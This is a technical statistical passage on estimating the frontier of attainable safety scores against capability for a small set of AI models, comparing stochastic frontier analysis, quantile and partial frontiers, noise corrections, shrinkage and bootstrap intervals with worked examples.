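Another option is to constrain the residuals to skew in the direction the model requires. Cai, Feng and colleagues add this constraint to the estimation, so the analyst need not change the model or find new data. Papadopoulos and Parmeter explain that this replaces an estimated σᵤ of zero with a small positive number, whose size depends on where the analyst sets the limit on skewness. Cai and colleagues offer a statistical criterion for choosing that limit, but it is not a property of the data. The method makes sense for an analyst who is already confident that shortfall exists, but it provides no new evidence of its size.

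### Using the noise that evaluators already know

Squaring the standard errors of the eight safety scores and averaging them gives a noise variance of 6.8. The squared residuals add up to 159.8, and dividing by 6 (eight models minus the two coefficients of the line) gives a residual variance of 26.6. Subtracting the noise variance leaves an unexplained variance of about 19.8.

If all of the residual variance comes from half-normal shortfall, then 0.36σᵤ² = 19.8. This gives σᵤ = 7.4 and an average shortfall of 5.9 points, so the frontier lies 5.9 points above the least-squares line. This calculation doesn't use the skewness of the residuals.

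*Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* builds the same idea into the likelihood. Its method, SFMA, takes a known standard error for each observation and estimates the frontier and the shortfall together. Because the noise cannot grow to account for the scatter, the estimated shortfall is less likely to be zero. If every model in the example has a noise variance of 6.8, maximum likelihood gives an average shortfall of a little over 5 points and a slightly flatter line. If there were no shortfall and the straight line were correct, noise of the known size would produce this much scatter only about one time in a thousand.

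With σᵤ = 7.4 and a noise variance of 6.8, the formula for individual shortfalls gives these estimates:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated shortfall (points) | 6.0 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 9.7 |

The 95% ranges are wide, at 3.8 to 13.5 for D and 0.2 to 7.2 for E, even if the line and both variances are exactly right. More test runs would narrow these ranges, but more models would not. With 800 runs per model instead of 200, D's range would shrink from about 4.8 points either side of the estimate to about 2.5.

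The straight line gives an impossible estimate for A. A scored 96%, so a shortfall of 6 points would put the frontier above 100%. Repeating the calculation in log-odds keeps the frontier below 100%, with values of 96.4% at A's capability and 88.1% at E's.

The average shortfall is also uncertain because eight models give only a rough estimate of the residual variance. If the residuals were roughly normal, the 95% interval for that variance would run from 11 to 129, which corresponds to an average shortfall of about 3 to 15 points. Without G, the estimated average shortfall drops from 5.9 to 3.6 points.

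The method also depends on the standard errors capturing all the noise. If the 200 runs were 40 scenarios repeated five times, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the noise variance would triple to 20.4 and the average shortfall would fall to 3.3 points. SFMA can include an extra noise term of unknown size for errors that the standard errors miss, but this brings back the original problem. In the example, the likelihood is highest with an extra noise variance of about 13 and no shortfall.

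SFMA can also discard outliers automatically, which protects a large data set from a few unusual observations. With eight models this is risky, because it could discard G, whose score fits the line worst but may be the best evidence of where the frontier lies.

### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different amounts of noise and shortfall are before seeing the scores, and then updates it using the likelihood. The result is a range of plausible shortfalls instead of a single best value, so a slight upward skew in the residuals does not reduce the estimated shortfall to zero.

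Two fits to the eight models show how much the prior matters. One has no shortfall and a noise variance of 20, and the other has an average shortfall of a little over 5 points and a noise variance of 6.8. The scores are only about 1.4 times as probable under the first fit as under the second. An analyst who had considered the two equally plausible would now give zero shortfall a probability of 59%. Maximum likelihood estimation returns only the first fit, so its estimate doesn't show that the second fits the scores almost as well.

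A prior can therefore help when it contains real information. For example, the number of test runs rules out most of the noise variances large enough to make zero shortfall plausible. Knowledge of typical shortfalls on similar tests would also help. If the prior were chosen for mathematical convenience, the estimate would mostly reflect the analyst's own assumptions, so the analyst should report how the estimate changes under several reasonable priors.

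### StoNED

Stochastic non-smooth envelopment of data (StoNED) replaces the straight line with a more flexible curve and then applies the SFA error model. The analyst first finds the least-squares curve that only rises or only falls and that bends outward, like the hull, then uses the skewness of the residuals to determine how far to raise it. Keshvari and Kuosmanen's stochastic version of the staircase works the same way but does not require the curve to bend outward.

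For the eight models, the first-stage curve slopes down gently from A to C, slightly more steeply from C to G, and then drops sharply to pass exactly through H. F has the largest residual, at −6.3, and G's falls to 5.5. The skewness is now −0.23, which has the expected sign, and the residuals' third moment implies an average shortfall of 3.1 points.

On the same percentages, the straight line and the isotonic curve both gave zero. StoNED succeeds here only because its curve bends near the most capable models, and a skewness of −0.23 is well within the error expected from eight points. Its second stage can fail the same way ordinary SFA does. In the simulations in *Estimating Stochastic Production Frontiers* (2015), StoNED's residuals were often skewed in the wrong direction, so it estimated negligible inefficiency where inefficiency was real. The paper proposes a Bayesian method that estimates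 the curve and the errors together. In the paper's tests with three inputs and inefficiency that varied with them, this method estimated the frontier more accurately than StoNED at every sample size.

*Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* makes a related criticism of StoNED's two stages. The first stage fixes the curve's shape before the second accounts for the errors, so known standard errors cannot influence the shape. In the example, the first-stage curve passes exactly through H even though H has the noisiest score.

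The following table gives the frontier's height in percent at the capabilities of four models, with the staircase and the hull for comparison.

| Method | At A | At E | At G | At H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFA (maximum likelihood) | 96.8 | 80.5 | 71.8 | 67.0 |
| Line shifted by largest residual | 104.9 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Known noise | 102.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| Known noise, in log-odds | 96.4 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 72.1 |
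| StoNED | 98.3 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 65.1 |
| Staircase | 96 | 84 | 80 | 62 |
| Upper convex hull | 96 | 86.7 | 80 | 62 |

Apart from standard SFA, the methods agree to within about 5 points at E, which has models on both sides. They differ by 13 points at H, because the straight lines' values there depend on the other models, while the staircase and the hull pass through H.

### When a bend looks like shortfall

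SFA treats every departure from the fitted curve as noise or shortfall, so it counts any error in the curve's shape as one or the other. Suppose the true frontier were the hull through A, C, G and H, and all eight models lay on it, with no noise or shortfall. A straight line fitted to those scores would still have a residual variance of 23.6, almost as much as the 26.6 in the actual example.

If each of these models had 200 test runs, the known-noise method would subtract the noise correctly but attribute the remaining variance to shortfall. On average, the residual variance would be about 30, and the method would estimate a typical shortfall of more than 6 points for models that had none. Standard SFA would probably produce a similar error, because the sharp drop at H would give the residuals a long lower tail.

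The estimated shortfall of 9.7 points for H in the original example may have the same cause. H is undominated, and its low score could mean that its developer did badly or that the frontier falls steeply above G's capability. Adding a quadratic term to the line does not show which, because the eight models are consistent with both a straight frontier and a bent one. The term reduces the sum of squared residuals from 159.8 to 147.5, but it leaves one fewer degree of freedom, so the residual variance rises from 26.6 to 29.5.

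### Sensitivity to the assumed error distributions

The half-normal distribution is a convention. Makieła and Mazur (2020), in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors*, list more than a dozen alternatives that researchers have used for inefficiency and note that theory offers very little guidance on which to choose. The choice affects the estimated average shortfall even when the noise is known. In the example, the unexplained variance of 19.8 implies an average shortfall of 5.9 points if shortfalls are half-normal, 4.5 if they are exponential, with a longer tail, and 7.7 if they are spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

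Treating the noise as normal is also an approximation. A safety score close to 100% has more room to fall than to rise. For a model that behaves safely 96% of the time, the noise in a score from 200 runs has a skewness of about −0.33. Noise alone can therefore skew the safest models' scores slightly downward, and SFA would count that skew as shortfall.

Makieła and Mazur propose a general model that includes most of the usual distributions as special cases, and they average the results over competing versions. Their error distributions have seven parameters and a straight-line frontier adds two more, so the model would have nine unknowns for eight scores. *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* suggests checking the skewness first and then testing the tails of the errors to choose suitable distributions, but we can learn almost nothing about tails from eight residuals.

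If the residuals have the wrong skewness, changing the shortfall distribution may not help. Horrace and Wright prove that, with normal noise, the least-squares line remains a stationary point for any continuous shortfall distribution that shrinks to zero as its variance does, including the half-normal, exponential and gamma. They warn that trying other distributions may be fruitless when true shortfalls vary little, because the data then contain too little information about any of these distributions.

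Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, measure how wrong the assumed distributions can be before a conclusion about efficiency fails. They let the true density of the noise differ from the assumed one by up to b at every point, and the density of inefficiency by up to c. For each c, they find the largest b at which the conclusion still holds. The resulting curve is the breakdown frontier, which bounds errors in the assumptions rather than performance.

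They applied this to 43 Philippine rice farms observed from 1990 to 1997. At the median residual, estimated efficiency was 0.835 with truncated-normal or exponential inefficiency and 0.803 with half-normal. The conclusion that efficiency was at least as high as estimated failed under any relaxation. This is expected, because the lower bound starts at the estimate and any relaxation reduces it.

The results for fixed thresholds are more informative. With truncated-normal inefficiency, the conclusion that efficiency at the median residual was at least 0.70 held for errors in the noise distribution of up to b = 0.128 when the inefficiency distribution was exactly right. When the inefficiency distribution could be wrong by c = 0.10, the limit fell to b = 0.043. For a threshold of 0.80, the limits were 0.028 and zero. These calculations keep the fitted frontier fixed, so they omit the further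 error that wrong distributions would cause in the frontier itself.

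## High-quantile curves and partial frontiers

One lucky or faulty score can move the staircase or the hull. With enough models, a high-quantile curve avoids this by running just inside the edge and leaving a small, chosen share of the models above it. Partial frontiers have the same purpose, but instead of fitting a curve, they replace the best score at each capability level with a less extreme summary.

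### The pinball loss

An analyst fits a quantile curve by minimising the pinball loss, the same penalty that defines the isotonic quantile. If a model's safety score is r points above the curve (with r negative if it is below), its loss is

ρ(r) = max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

where τ is the share of models that should lie below the curve. At τ = 0.98, each point of distance costs 0.98 for a model above the curve and 0.02 for a model below it, a ratio of 49 to 1.

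Suppose 100 models have the same capability, so that the curve is a single height. If three models are above it, raising it by a small amount d reduces the loss from those three by 2.94d and increases the loss from the other 97 by 1.94d, so the curve should be higher. If only one model is above it, lowering it reduces the total loss. The loss is lowest with two models above. Only the number of models on each side matters, so the curve stays where it is if the top score rises from 90 to 99.

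### A quantile curve from thousands of models

The largest application to language models is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, in which Zhang, Jin and colleagues ask what benchmark score a developer can expect from a given amount of training compute. They used about 5,000 existing checkpoints (saved versions of models) and tested about 2,400 more. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the 0.98 quantile of the score against the logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute.

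Zhang and colleagues chose a quantile over the maximum partly because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models tested, even if the models are no better, and partly because of outliers. One small model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. Such isolated results can come from training on the test questions, although the researchers did not investigate this case.

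They compared four families of curves:

- a constant, which ignores compute
- a separate constant for each range of compute
- a sigmoid, y₀ + Lσ(a + bz), where z is log compute and σ is the logistic function
- an I-spline, a more flexible curve that also never falls

The curves were tested by dividing the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitting each curve to one period and checking it on the next. The calibration error is the gap between the share of models below the curve and the intended 98%.

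| Curve | Calibration error, same period (%) | Calibration error, next period (%) | Pinball loss, next period (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.12 | 3.60 | 6.23 |
| Constant for each range | 1.66 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| I-spline | 1.83 | 2.41 | 4.92 |
| Sigmoid | 1.84 | 2.21 | 4.93 |

The sigmoid had the lowest calibration error on later models, but this measure is weak on its own. A curve set uselessly high, above every model, would have an error of exactly 2%, lower than any of the four curves tested. The pinball loss penalises such a curve for its height. The sigmoid's pinball loss was 21% lower than the constant's, but the three curves that used compute had nearly equal losses. The results are good evidence that attainable scores depend on compute, but only slight evidence for the sigmoid's shape. The checks covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they do not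 test how well the sigmoid extrapolates beyond the data.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the sigmoid stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, too many later models scored above the curve. A separate analysis by model size estimated that the mathematics score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period the data covered. A curve fitted to old and new models together would blend very different frontiers, and the same could happen with safety if training methods improve quickly.

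Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to locate the curve. They took a model's number of parameters as the cost of testing it and chose models as follows:

1. Test a few starting models, including those with the least and most compute, and fit a rough sigmoid.
2. For every untested model, calculate how much its result would reduce the average variance of the curve's height across the range of compute. This depends on the model's compute, not its score.
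3. Add a bonus for models in ranges of compute with few tests so far.
4. Test the model with the largest gain per unit of cost, and repeat until the budget runs out.

This scheme came close to the full curve with about 20% of the budget, and with 5% on two benchmarks. It does not use the candidates' scores, so it does not favour models that scored well by chance. It reduces the budget only when many models provide nearly the same information, so an evaluator with eight models cannot leave any out.

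The study relates capability to compute rather than safety to capability, and its data set is far larger than that of any safety plot. In each period, more than 100 models shared a single base, Llama-3-8B. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, began with 21 models and expanded to 40, less than a hundredth of the compute study's total. That expansion changed the correlation between capability and the audit's misalignment measure from −0.45 to −0.16.

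### The same method with eight models

With only eight models, a 0.98-quantile line has no model above it, as with the isotonic quantile. Of the straight lines that lie on or above every point, the one with the smallest pinball loss is the lowest at the models' average capability, 47.25.

In the example, this line passes through C and G. It extends the middle segment of the hull in both directions, with heights of 99.3 at A, 86.7 at E and 76.2 at H. The estimate is no longer robust, because two scores determine the whole line. If G scored 86 instead of 80, the line would rise by 7.7 points at H.

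Choosing a lower quantile helps only a little. The line through C and G minimises the loss for every τ above about 0.79, so the 80%, 90% and 98% lines are identical. At τ = 0.75, the line runs through A and G, so it leaves C 2.2 points above it but still depends on G. A sigmoid would be no safer, because it has four parameters to fit to eight points.

### How many models a quantile needs

With n models, the expected number above the true τ-quantile curve is n(1 − τ). Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, warn that sample quantiles can be very inaccurate when this number is below 1. With eight models and τ = 0.98, the expected number is 0.16, and there is an 85% chance that none lies above the curve. An evaluator would need 149 models for a 95% chance of seeing at least one above it.

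Reliable error bars require many more. As a rule of thumb, Chernozhukov and colleagues require about 30 expected models beyond the curve for each parameter before using the usual normal approximation. Experiments in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) suggest that 15 to 20 are enough when the horizontal variable is continuous, as capability is. A straight line has two parameters, which gives these sample sizes:

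| Quantile | One model expected above | 15 to 20 per parameter | 30 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 150–200 | 300 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 300–400 | 600 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 600–800 | 1,200 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,500–2,000 | 3,000 |

A sigmoid with four parameters would need twice as many models in the last two columns. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend methods from extreme value theory for samples below these sizes. These methods replace the normal approximation with one designed for the tails, but they also need data. One of them repeatedly refits the curve to subsets of the sample, with a suggested subset size of 50 plus the square root of the sample size.

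### Which quantile is closest to the frontier

A quantile curve differs from the frontier f even with unlimited models. Without noise, it lies below f by an amount that depends on how many models have small shortfalls. With noise, some models score above f by luck, so a high enough quantile curve also lies above f.

The known-noise method in the previous section estimated half-normal shortfalls averaging 5.9 points and a noise variance of 6.8. With those values, about 11% of models would score above the true frontier f, so the 90% curve would almost coincide with f, while the 98% curve would be nearly 3 points too high. If the 200 runs were really 40 scenarios repeated five times, the estimated noise would be larger and the shortfalls smaller. About 26% of models would then score above f, and the 74% curve would be the closest to it. The right quantile therefore depends on the balance of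 noise and shortfall, which the analyst was trying to avoid estimating.

A simpler problem is that ties at the top can make all the high quantiles equal. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that 11 of 22 models refused every request in one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). When half of the scores are perfect, every quantile above the median is 100%.

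### Order-m frontiers

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2000), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed comparing each unit with the best of a few units instead of the best of all. For the trade-off frontier, the analyst draws m models at random, with replacement, from those whose capability is at least c, and records the highest safety score. The order-m frontier at c is the average of that score over all possible draws.

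No simulation is necessary. If N models qualify and S₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest of their safety scores, the chance that all m draws score no higher than S₍ᵢ₎ is (i/N)ᵐ. The chance that S₍ᵢ₎ is the highest score drawn is therefore the difference between two such terms, and the frontier is

Σ S₍ᵢ₎ × [(i/N)ᵐ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵐ]

At capability 50, the qualifying models are H, F, G and E, with scores of 62, 70, 80 and 84. For m = 3, their weights are 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64, so the order-3 frontier is

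(1 × 62 + 7 × 70 + 19 × 80 + 37 × 84)/64 = 80.9

The staircase at the same capability is 84.

As m grows, the frontier approaches the staircase of best scores. At capability 50, it is 74.0 for m = 1 (the plain average), 82.7 for m = 5 and 83.8 for m = 10. Cazals and colleagues describe m as a trimming or smoothing parameter and suggest trying a few values. Their application used about 10,000 French post offices.

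Fixing m also makes sets of different sizes easier to compare. A staircase tends to rise as evaluators add models, but an order-3 frontier always describes the best of three draws. Samples of 21 and 40 models from the same population would have order-3 frontiers of similar height, apart from chance. The sampling error of the estimated order-3 frontier shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), but the estimate converges to the order-3 frontier, which stays below the staircase however many models there are.

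### Order-alpha frontiers

The order-alpha frontier uses a quantile instead of an average. At each capability c, it is the lowest observed safety score such that at least a share α of the qualifying models score at or below it. At capability 50, where four models qualify, α = 0.75 gives the third-lowest score, 80. With α = 0.98, the frontier is the highest qualifying score whenever fewer than 50 models qualify, so for models A to H it matches the staircase.

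Daouia and Gijbels, in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling*, show how order-m and order-α frontiers correspond. The order-m frontier is the mean of the best of m draws, and the order-α frontier is the median of the best of m draws when α = (1/2)^(1/m). For m = 3, α = 0.794.

| Frontier | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 96 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 80 | 62 |
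| Order-m, m = 3 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 62 |
| Order-alpha, α = 0.794 | 93 | 90 | 84 | 81 | 84 | 80 | 80 | 62 |

Both partial frontiers rise with capability in places, which free disposal rules out for the true frontier. The order-3 frontier rises from 76.7 at F to 77.8 at G because the calculation includes F's low score at F's capability but not at G's. The order-alpha frontier rises from 81 at D to 84 at E.

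Neither is reliably robust in such a small set. Daouia and Gijbels prove that one sufficiently extreme score can move an order-m frontier by any amount, because the top score always has some weight. Safety scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits the shift, but the top score's weight can be large. At G's capability only two models qualify, and G has 7/8 of the weight when m = 3. A 6-point error in its score would move the frontier there by 5.25 points.

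An order-alpha frontier can leave out a share of about 1 − α of the qualifying models, however high they score. Past that limit it jumps to the staircase, while the order-m frontier approaches it gradually. With eight qualifying models, the matching order-alpha frontier reaches the staircase at m = 6. Daouia and Gijbels therefore advise checking whether both frontiers lead to similar conclusions. They also use the gap between the two to find outliers, because an isolated high score makes the gap widen sharply and then shrink slowly as m increases.

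The order-alpha frontier also differs from a quantile curve because it pools all models with a capability of at least c, while a quantile curve describes only models with a capability of c. If the frontier falls steeply, the pool includes many models that could not have matched the safety scores attainable at c. More data did not reduce the resulting error in the simulations that Dai and colleagues used to test the isotonic quantile, because the two methods estimate different quantities. The order-alpha estimate of the 90% quantile curve was too low by 0.97 on average with 50 units and by 1.02 with 1,000.

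A simpler version suits small samples better. Daouia and colleagues consider a frontier that skips a fixed number k of the top scores at each capability, and show that without noise it still approaches the true frontier as the sample grows. With k = 1, it is the second-highest score among the qualifying models, which gives 93, 90, 84, 81, 80, 70 and 62 from A to G and no value at H. This curve never rises with capability, and at every point on it at least two qualifying models score that high or higher. No error in a single score, however large, could lift it above the original staircase. However, the curve has a large downward bias where few models qualify. At G's capability it is at 62 instead of 80, because H is the only other model that capable.

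## Correcting an envelope for noise and putting an interval on it

Lucky scores raise an envelope and missing models lower it, so correcting for only one of these errors can make the estimate worse. Stochastic frontier analysis deals with noise by fitting a new curve, whereas the methods below keep the envelope and either adjust it or put an interval around it.

### How far luck raises the best score

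Suppose five models are equally safe and each score has a standard error of 2.6 points, like E's. The highest score is too low only if all five are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 32. On average it is 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 3 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of models:

| Equally safe models | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.87 |
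| Bias in points, if the standard error is 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

*The Capability Frontier*, which traces the idea to a 1971 paper on competitive bidding, approximates the bias for L equal models as √(2 ln L) standard errors. The formula is meant for large L and gives 1.79 for five models, so an analyst with only a few models should use the exact values above.

Noise inflates the top score most when the models are equally safe. If one model is 10 points safer than the rest, it will nearly always score highest, and its score will be about right on average.

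### When missing models matter more

Suppose the frontier is flat and models' true scores are spread evenly over the 20 points below it. Without noise, the best score among eight models would be 2.2 points below the frontier on average. Noise raises the best measured score, so with a standard error of 2.6 points it is only about 1.2 points too low. The two biases cancel at about 13 models, and with more models the envelope is too high. With four times as many runs per model, they cancel at about 27 models.

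If the true scores are spread over only 5 points, the biases cancel with three models, and with eight the envelope is about 1.7 points too high. The bias from noise is therefore larger than the bias from missing models when many models are just below the frontier, and smaller when few come close. Missing models also matter more relative to noise at the right-hand end of the curve, where few models qualify.

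Testing more models does not bring an envelope up to the true frontier if developers all use methods that fall short of it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the most that training could raise a model's reward, a score for how well its answers match people's preferences. This limit depends on how far the model moves from the original, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). On a safety task, two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below the limit, while generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to it. An envelope through the PPO and GRPO results alone would be too low however many of them an evaluator tested. The size of the gap can't be applied directly to a safety–capability chart, because the paper's horizontal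 axis is change from the original model, which researchers use as a rough proxy for lost capability.

### Two corrections from The Capability Frontier

*The Capability Frontier* estimates how well a perfect router would do if it sent every prompt to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that builds model routers. They generated ten answers to each benchmark prompt with each of 21 models. The naive estimate takes the highest of the 21 success rates on each prompt and averages these maxima over all prompts.

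This inflated accuracy by about 1% on average and by up to 8.7%. The largest gap was on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, where the naive estimate was 53.6% and the corrected one 49.1%. On several easier benchmarks the two estimates were almost identical, because a model that always succeeds or always fails has no noise to inflate the maximum.

The first correction extrapolates over repeated samples. The analyst recalculates the naive estimate using fewer answers per prompt, sees how it falls as the number of answers G rises, and fits

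naive estimate = α + βG^(−λ)

The bias disappears as G grows, so α is the corrected value. In simulations, λ was between 0.25 and 0.75, but the formula fitted well only with about 50 or more answers per prompt. With ten answers, the researchers had to use a more flexible five-parameter curve, which could be fitted to at most ten points.

The second correction is a latent-variable model in which each prompt has an unobserved difficulty and topic, and each model has an unobserved aptitude for each topic. A small neural network converts these into a probability of success, and the analyst takes the maximum over the fitted probabilities instead of the raw success rates. A lucky run of ten answers then counts for less if the model does poorly on similar prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the structure is ad hoc, and they checked both corrections on synthetic data with known answers.

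The 8.7% can't be used to estimate the error in a safety–capability envelope, because the router chooses a model for every prompt. Each choice is based on ten answers, with a standard error of up to 16 points, and the bias is upward on every prompt, so averaging over prompts does not remove it. An envelope instead compares whole-model scores, each based on 200 runs in the eight-model example.

Extrapolation can still be adapted to an envelope, with care. Suppose the true scores of E and G were exactly 84 and 80. The staircase at E's capability would average 84.3 with 200 runs per model and 84.7 with 100. Extrapolating with λ = 0.5, the correct value for models with equal true scores, would give 83.2, which is too low because the bias shrinks faster when one model is clearly ahead.

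### How often each model is undominated

For a small plot, it is simpler to redraw the scores:

1. For each model, draw a new safety score from a normal distribution centred on the measured score, with the measured standard error. If the capability scores have standard errors, redraw them too.
2. Rebuild the envelope from the new scores, and record its height and which models are undominated.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report how often each model was undominated.

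The normal distribution works badly for scores near 100%, and a perfect score has a standard error of zero, so it would be the same in every draw. An analyst can instead draw each score from a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of safe runs plus one and the number of unsafe runs plus one.

Two models can be compared by hand. E leads G by 4 points, with a standard error of 3.84. That lead is 1.04 standard errors, so the probability that E is safer than G is about 0.85. D trails E by 3 points with a standard error of 3.80, or 0.79 standard errors, so the probability that D is safer than E is about 0.21. These probabilities assume that all true scores were equally plausible before the test.

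D also has to beat G to be undominated, which lowers its chance slightly. With capability scores fixed, the results for all eight models are:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated in the measured scores | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Share of redraws in which undominated (%) | 90 | 14 | >99 | 18 | 85 | 1 | >99 | 100 |

The full measured frontier of A, C, E, G and H appears in only about 54% of redraws. H is on the frontier in 100% of them, but this is not evidence about its safety, because the most capable model is undominated whatever its safety score. Giving the capability scores a standard error of 2 raises the share of redraws in which F is on the frontier to about 8%.

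These shares depend on accurate standard errors. Repeating 40 scenarios five times gives larger standard errors, which would lower the probability that E is safer than G to 0.73 and raise the probability that D is safer than E to 0.32. If all the models were tested on the same scenarios and the evaluator has the individual results, it is better to redraw whole scenarios and recalculate every model's score from them, because this preserves the correlation between repeats and the pairing between models.

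The redraws also give an interval for the envelope's height. At E's capability, the middle 95% of redrawn heights runs from 79.8 to 89.1, which is 4.2 points below the measured 84 to 5.1 above it. If the measured height differs from the true height in the same way that the redrawn heights differ from the measured one, a 95% interval for the true height runs from 84 − 5.1 to 84 + 4.2, or 78.9 to 88.2. The true height here is the one that unlimited testing of these eight models would give, so the interval does not account for models that nobody has built.

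The average redrawn height at E's capability is 84.3, which suggests that noise has raised the envelope there by 0.3 points. The estimated increase is 0.7 points at D's capability and 0.2 or less elsewhere. Subtracting these amounts is reasonable, but it corrects too little when models are nearly tied. Luck has already spread out the measured scores of tied models, so the redraws start from scores that differ more than the models do. For the five equally safe models above, this method would find, on average, only 1.25 of the 3 points of bias.

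### Shrinking scores towards a trend

Shrinkage deals with ties better because it changes the scores before the analyst draws the envelope. Each score moves towards a fitted trend, and noisier scores move further:

shrunken score = trend + w × (score − trend), with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the models' true scores around the trend. If the true scores all lie on the trend, τ² is zero and every score moves onto the trend. With five equal models and a flat trend, this would remove the whole 3-point bias.

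The least-squares line through the eight models can serve as the trend, and τ² is the variance around that line not explained by noise, which is 19.8. The weight on G's measured score is then 19.8/(19.8 + 8.0) = 0.71, where 8.0 is the noise variance of that score. The trend at G's capability is 71.8, so its corrected score is 77.7, down from 80.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
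| Measured score | 96 | 90 | 93 | 81 | 84 | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| Shrunken score | 96.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 77.7 | 63.9 |

The same five models remain undominated, but E's lead over D shrinks from 3 points to 1.

Shrinkage is risky here because it treats exceptional scores as probable luck, and a frontier depends on exceptional models. If G's developer has found a better safety method, G's true score may be 80, and the correction removes more than 2 points of real progress. Eight models are also too few to estimate τ² well. The 95% interval for the residual variance, 11 to 129, allows weights for G from 0.34 to 0.94, which would put its shrunken score anywhere from 74.6 to 79.5.

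An evaluator can settle the matter by testing G again. If it still scored 80 after 800 runs in total, its weight would rise to 0.91 and its shrunken score to 79.3. If retesting is impossible, the analyst can assume that true scores have a heavier-tailed distribution, which shrinks moderate departures from the trend but leaves extreme ones mostly unchanged. Publishing the unshrunken envelope as well is sensible, because readers can then see how much shrinking the scores toward the trend has changed the envelope.

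### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at an edge

The intervals so far take the eight models as given. An interval for the frontier f itself must also allow for which models happen to exist. Sampling error can remain even if these eight are the only ones. Simar and Wilson (1999), in *Performance of the Bootstrap for DEA Estimators and Iterating the Principle*, make the same point about firms. If a new firm could outperform every existing one, even a complete list of firms is only a sample of what is possible.

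The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate sampling error, and it works well for averages but not for envelopes. An analyst with n units draws n of them at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results approximates how much the estimate would vary across new samples.

The staircase at G's capability shows why. A bootstrap sample of eight includes G at least once with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%, and the staircase is then exactly 80. In another 24% of samples, H is present without G and the staircase is 62. In the remaining 10%, neither is present and the staircase is undefined there. Real sampling error does not concentrate on one value like this. Without noise, the staircase would fall short of f by a different amount in each new sample and would almost never match it exactly. More data does not help, because the chance of drawing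 the top unit approaches about 63% as the sample grows.

Isotonic curves have a similar problem. *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) studies the Grenander estimator, which fits a falling curve to a probability density in much the same way as isotonic regression. The bootstrap's estimate of the 95th percentile kept fluctuating widely as the samples grew from 500 to 10,000 points. Drawing the bootstrap samples from a smoothed version of the fitted distribution fixed this.

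### The smoothed bootstrap

Simar and Wilson (1995), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Efficiency Scores*, proposed a similar repair for frontiers. Instead of redrawing the units, they redraw how far each unit lies from the frontier, using a smooth distribution. For a safety–capability hull, the steps are:

1. Divide each model's safety score by the hull's height at its capability to get an efficiency. D's is 81/90.1 = 0.90, and A, C, G and H have an efficiency of 1.
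2. For each model, pick one of the eight efficiencies at random and add a small normal error whose size, the bandwidth, the analyst chooses.
3. If the result is above 1, reflect it, so that 1.03 becomes 0.97. Then rescale the set slightly, because the added errors have increased its variance.
4. Keep each model's capability and multiply the hull's height there by the new efficiency. If D drew 0.97, its artificial score would be 87.4.
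5. Fit a new hull to the artificial scores and record how far it lies below the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 2,000 times.

The new hull falls short of the original roughly as the original falls short of f. If the new hulls were 3 points lower on average at some capability, the analyst would estimate that f is 3 points above the original hull there. The spread of these differences between hulls gives the interval. The software package in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) runs 2,000 repetitions by default and offers several rules for choosing the bandwidth.

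Simar and Wilson tried the method on 19 electric utilities with three inputs and one output. Eight had an efficiency of 1.00, which the correction lowered to between 0.925 and 0.943. One utility with an original efficiency of 0.96 fell only to 0.938, which put it ahead of six of the eight. The intervals were wide, and the interval for one of the eight ran from 0.86 to 1.05, although an efficiency above 1 is impossible. Bandwidths from 0.01 to 0.04 gave similar results.

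Correcting the bias can increase the mean squared error, which is b² + σ² for an estimate with bias b and variance σ². Simar and Wilson later noted that the corrected estimate has a variance of about 4σ², so they advise correcting only when σ² is less than a third of b². By that rule, the correction was worthwhile for only two of the 19 utilities, and for none of the eight that had scored 1.00.

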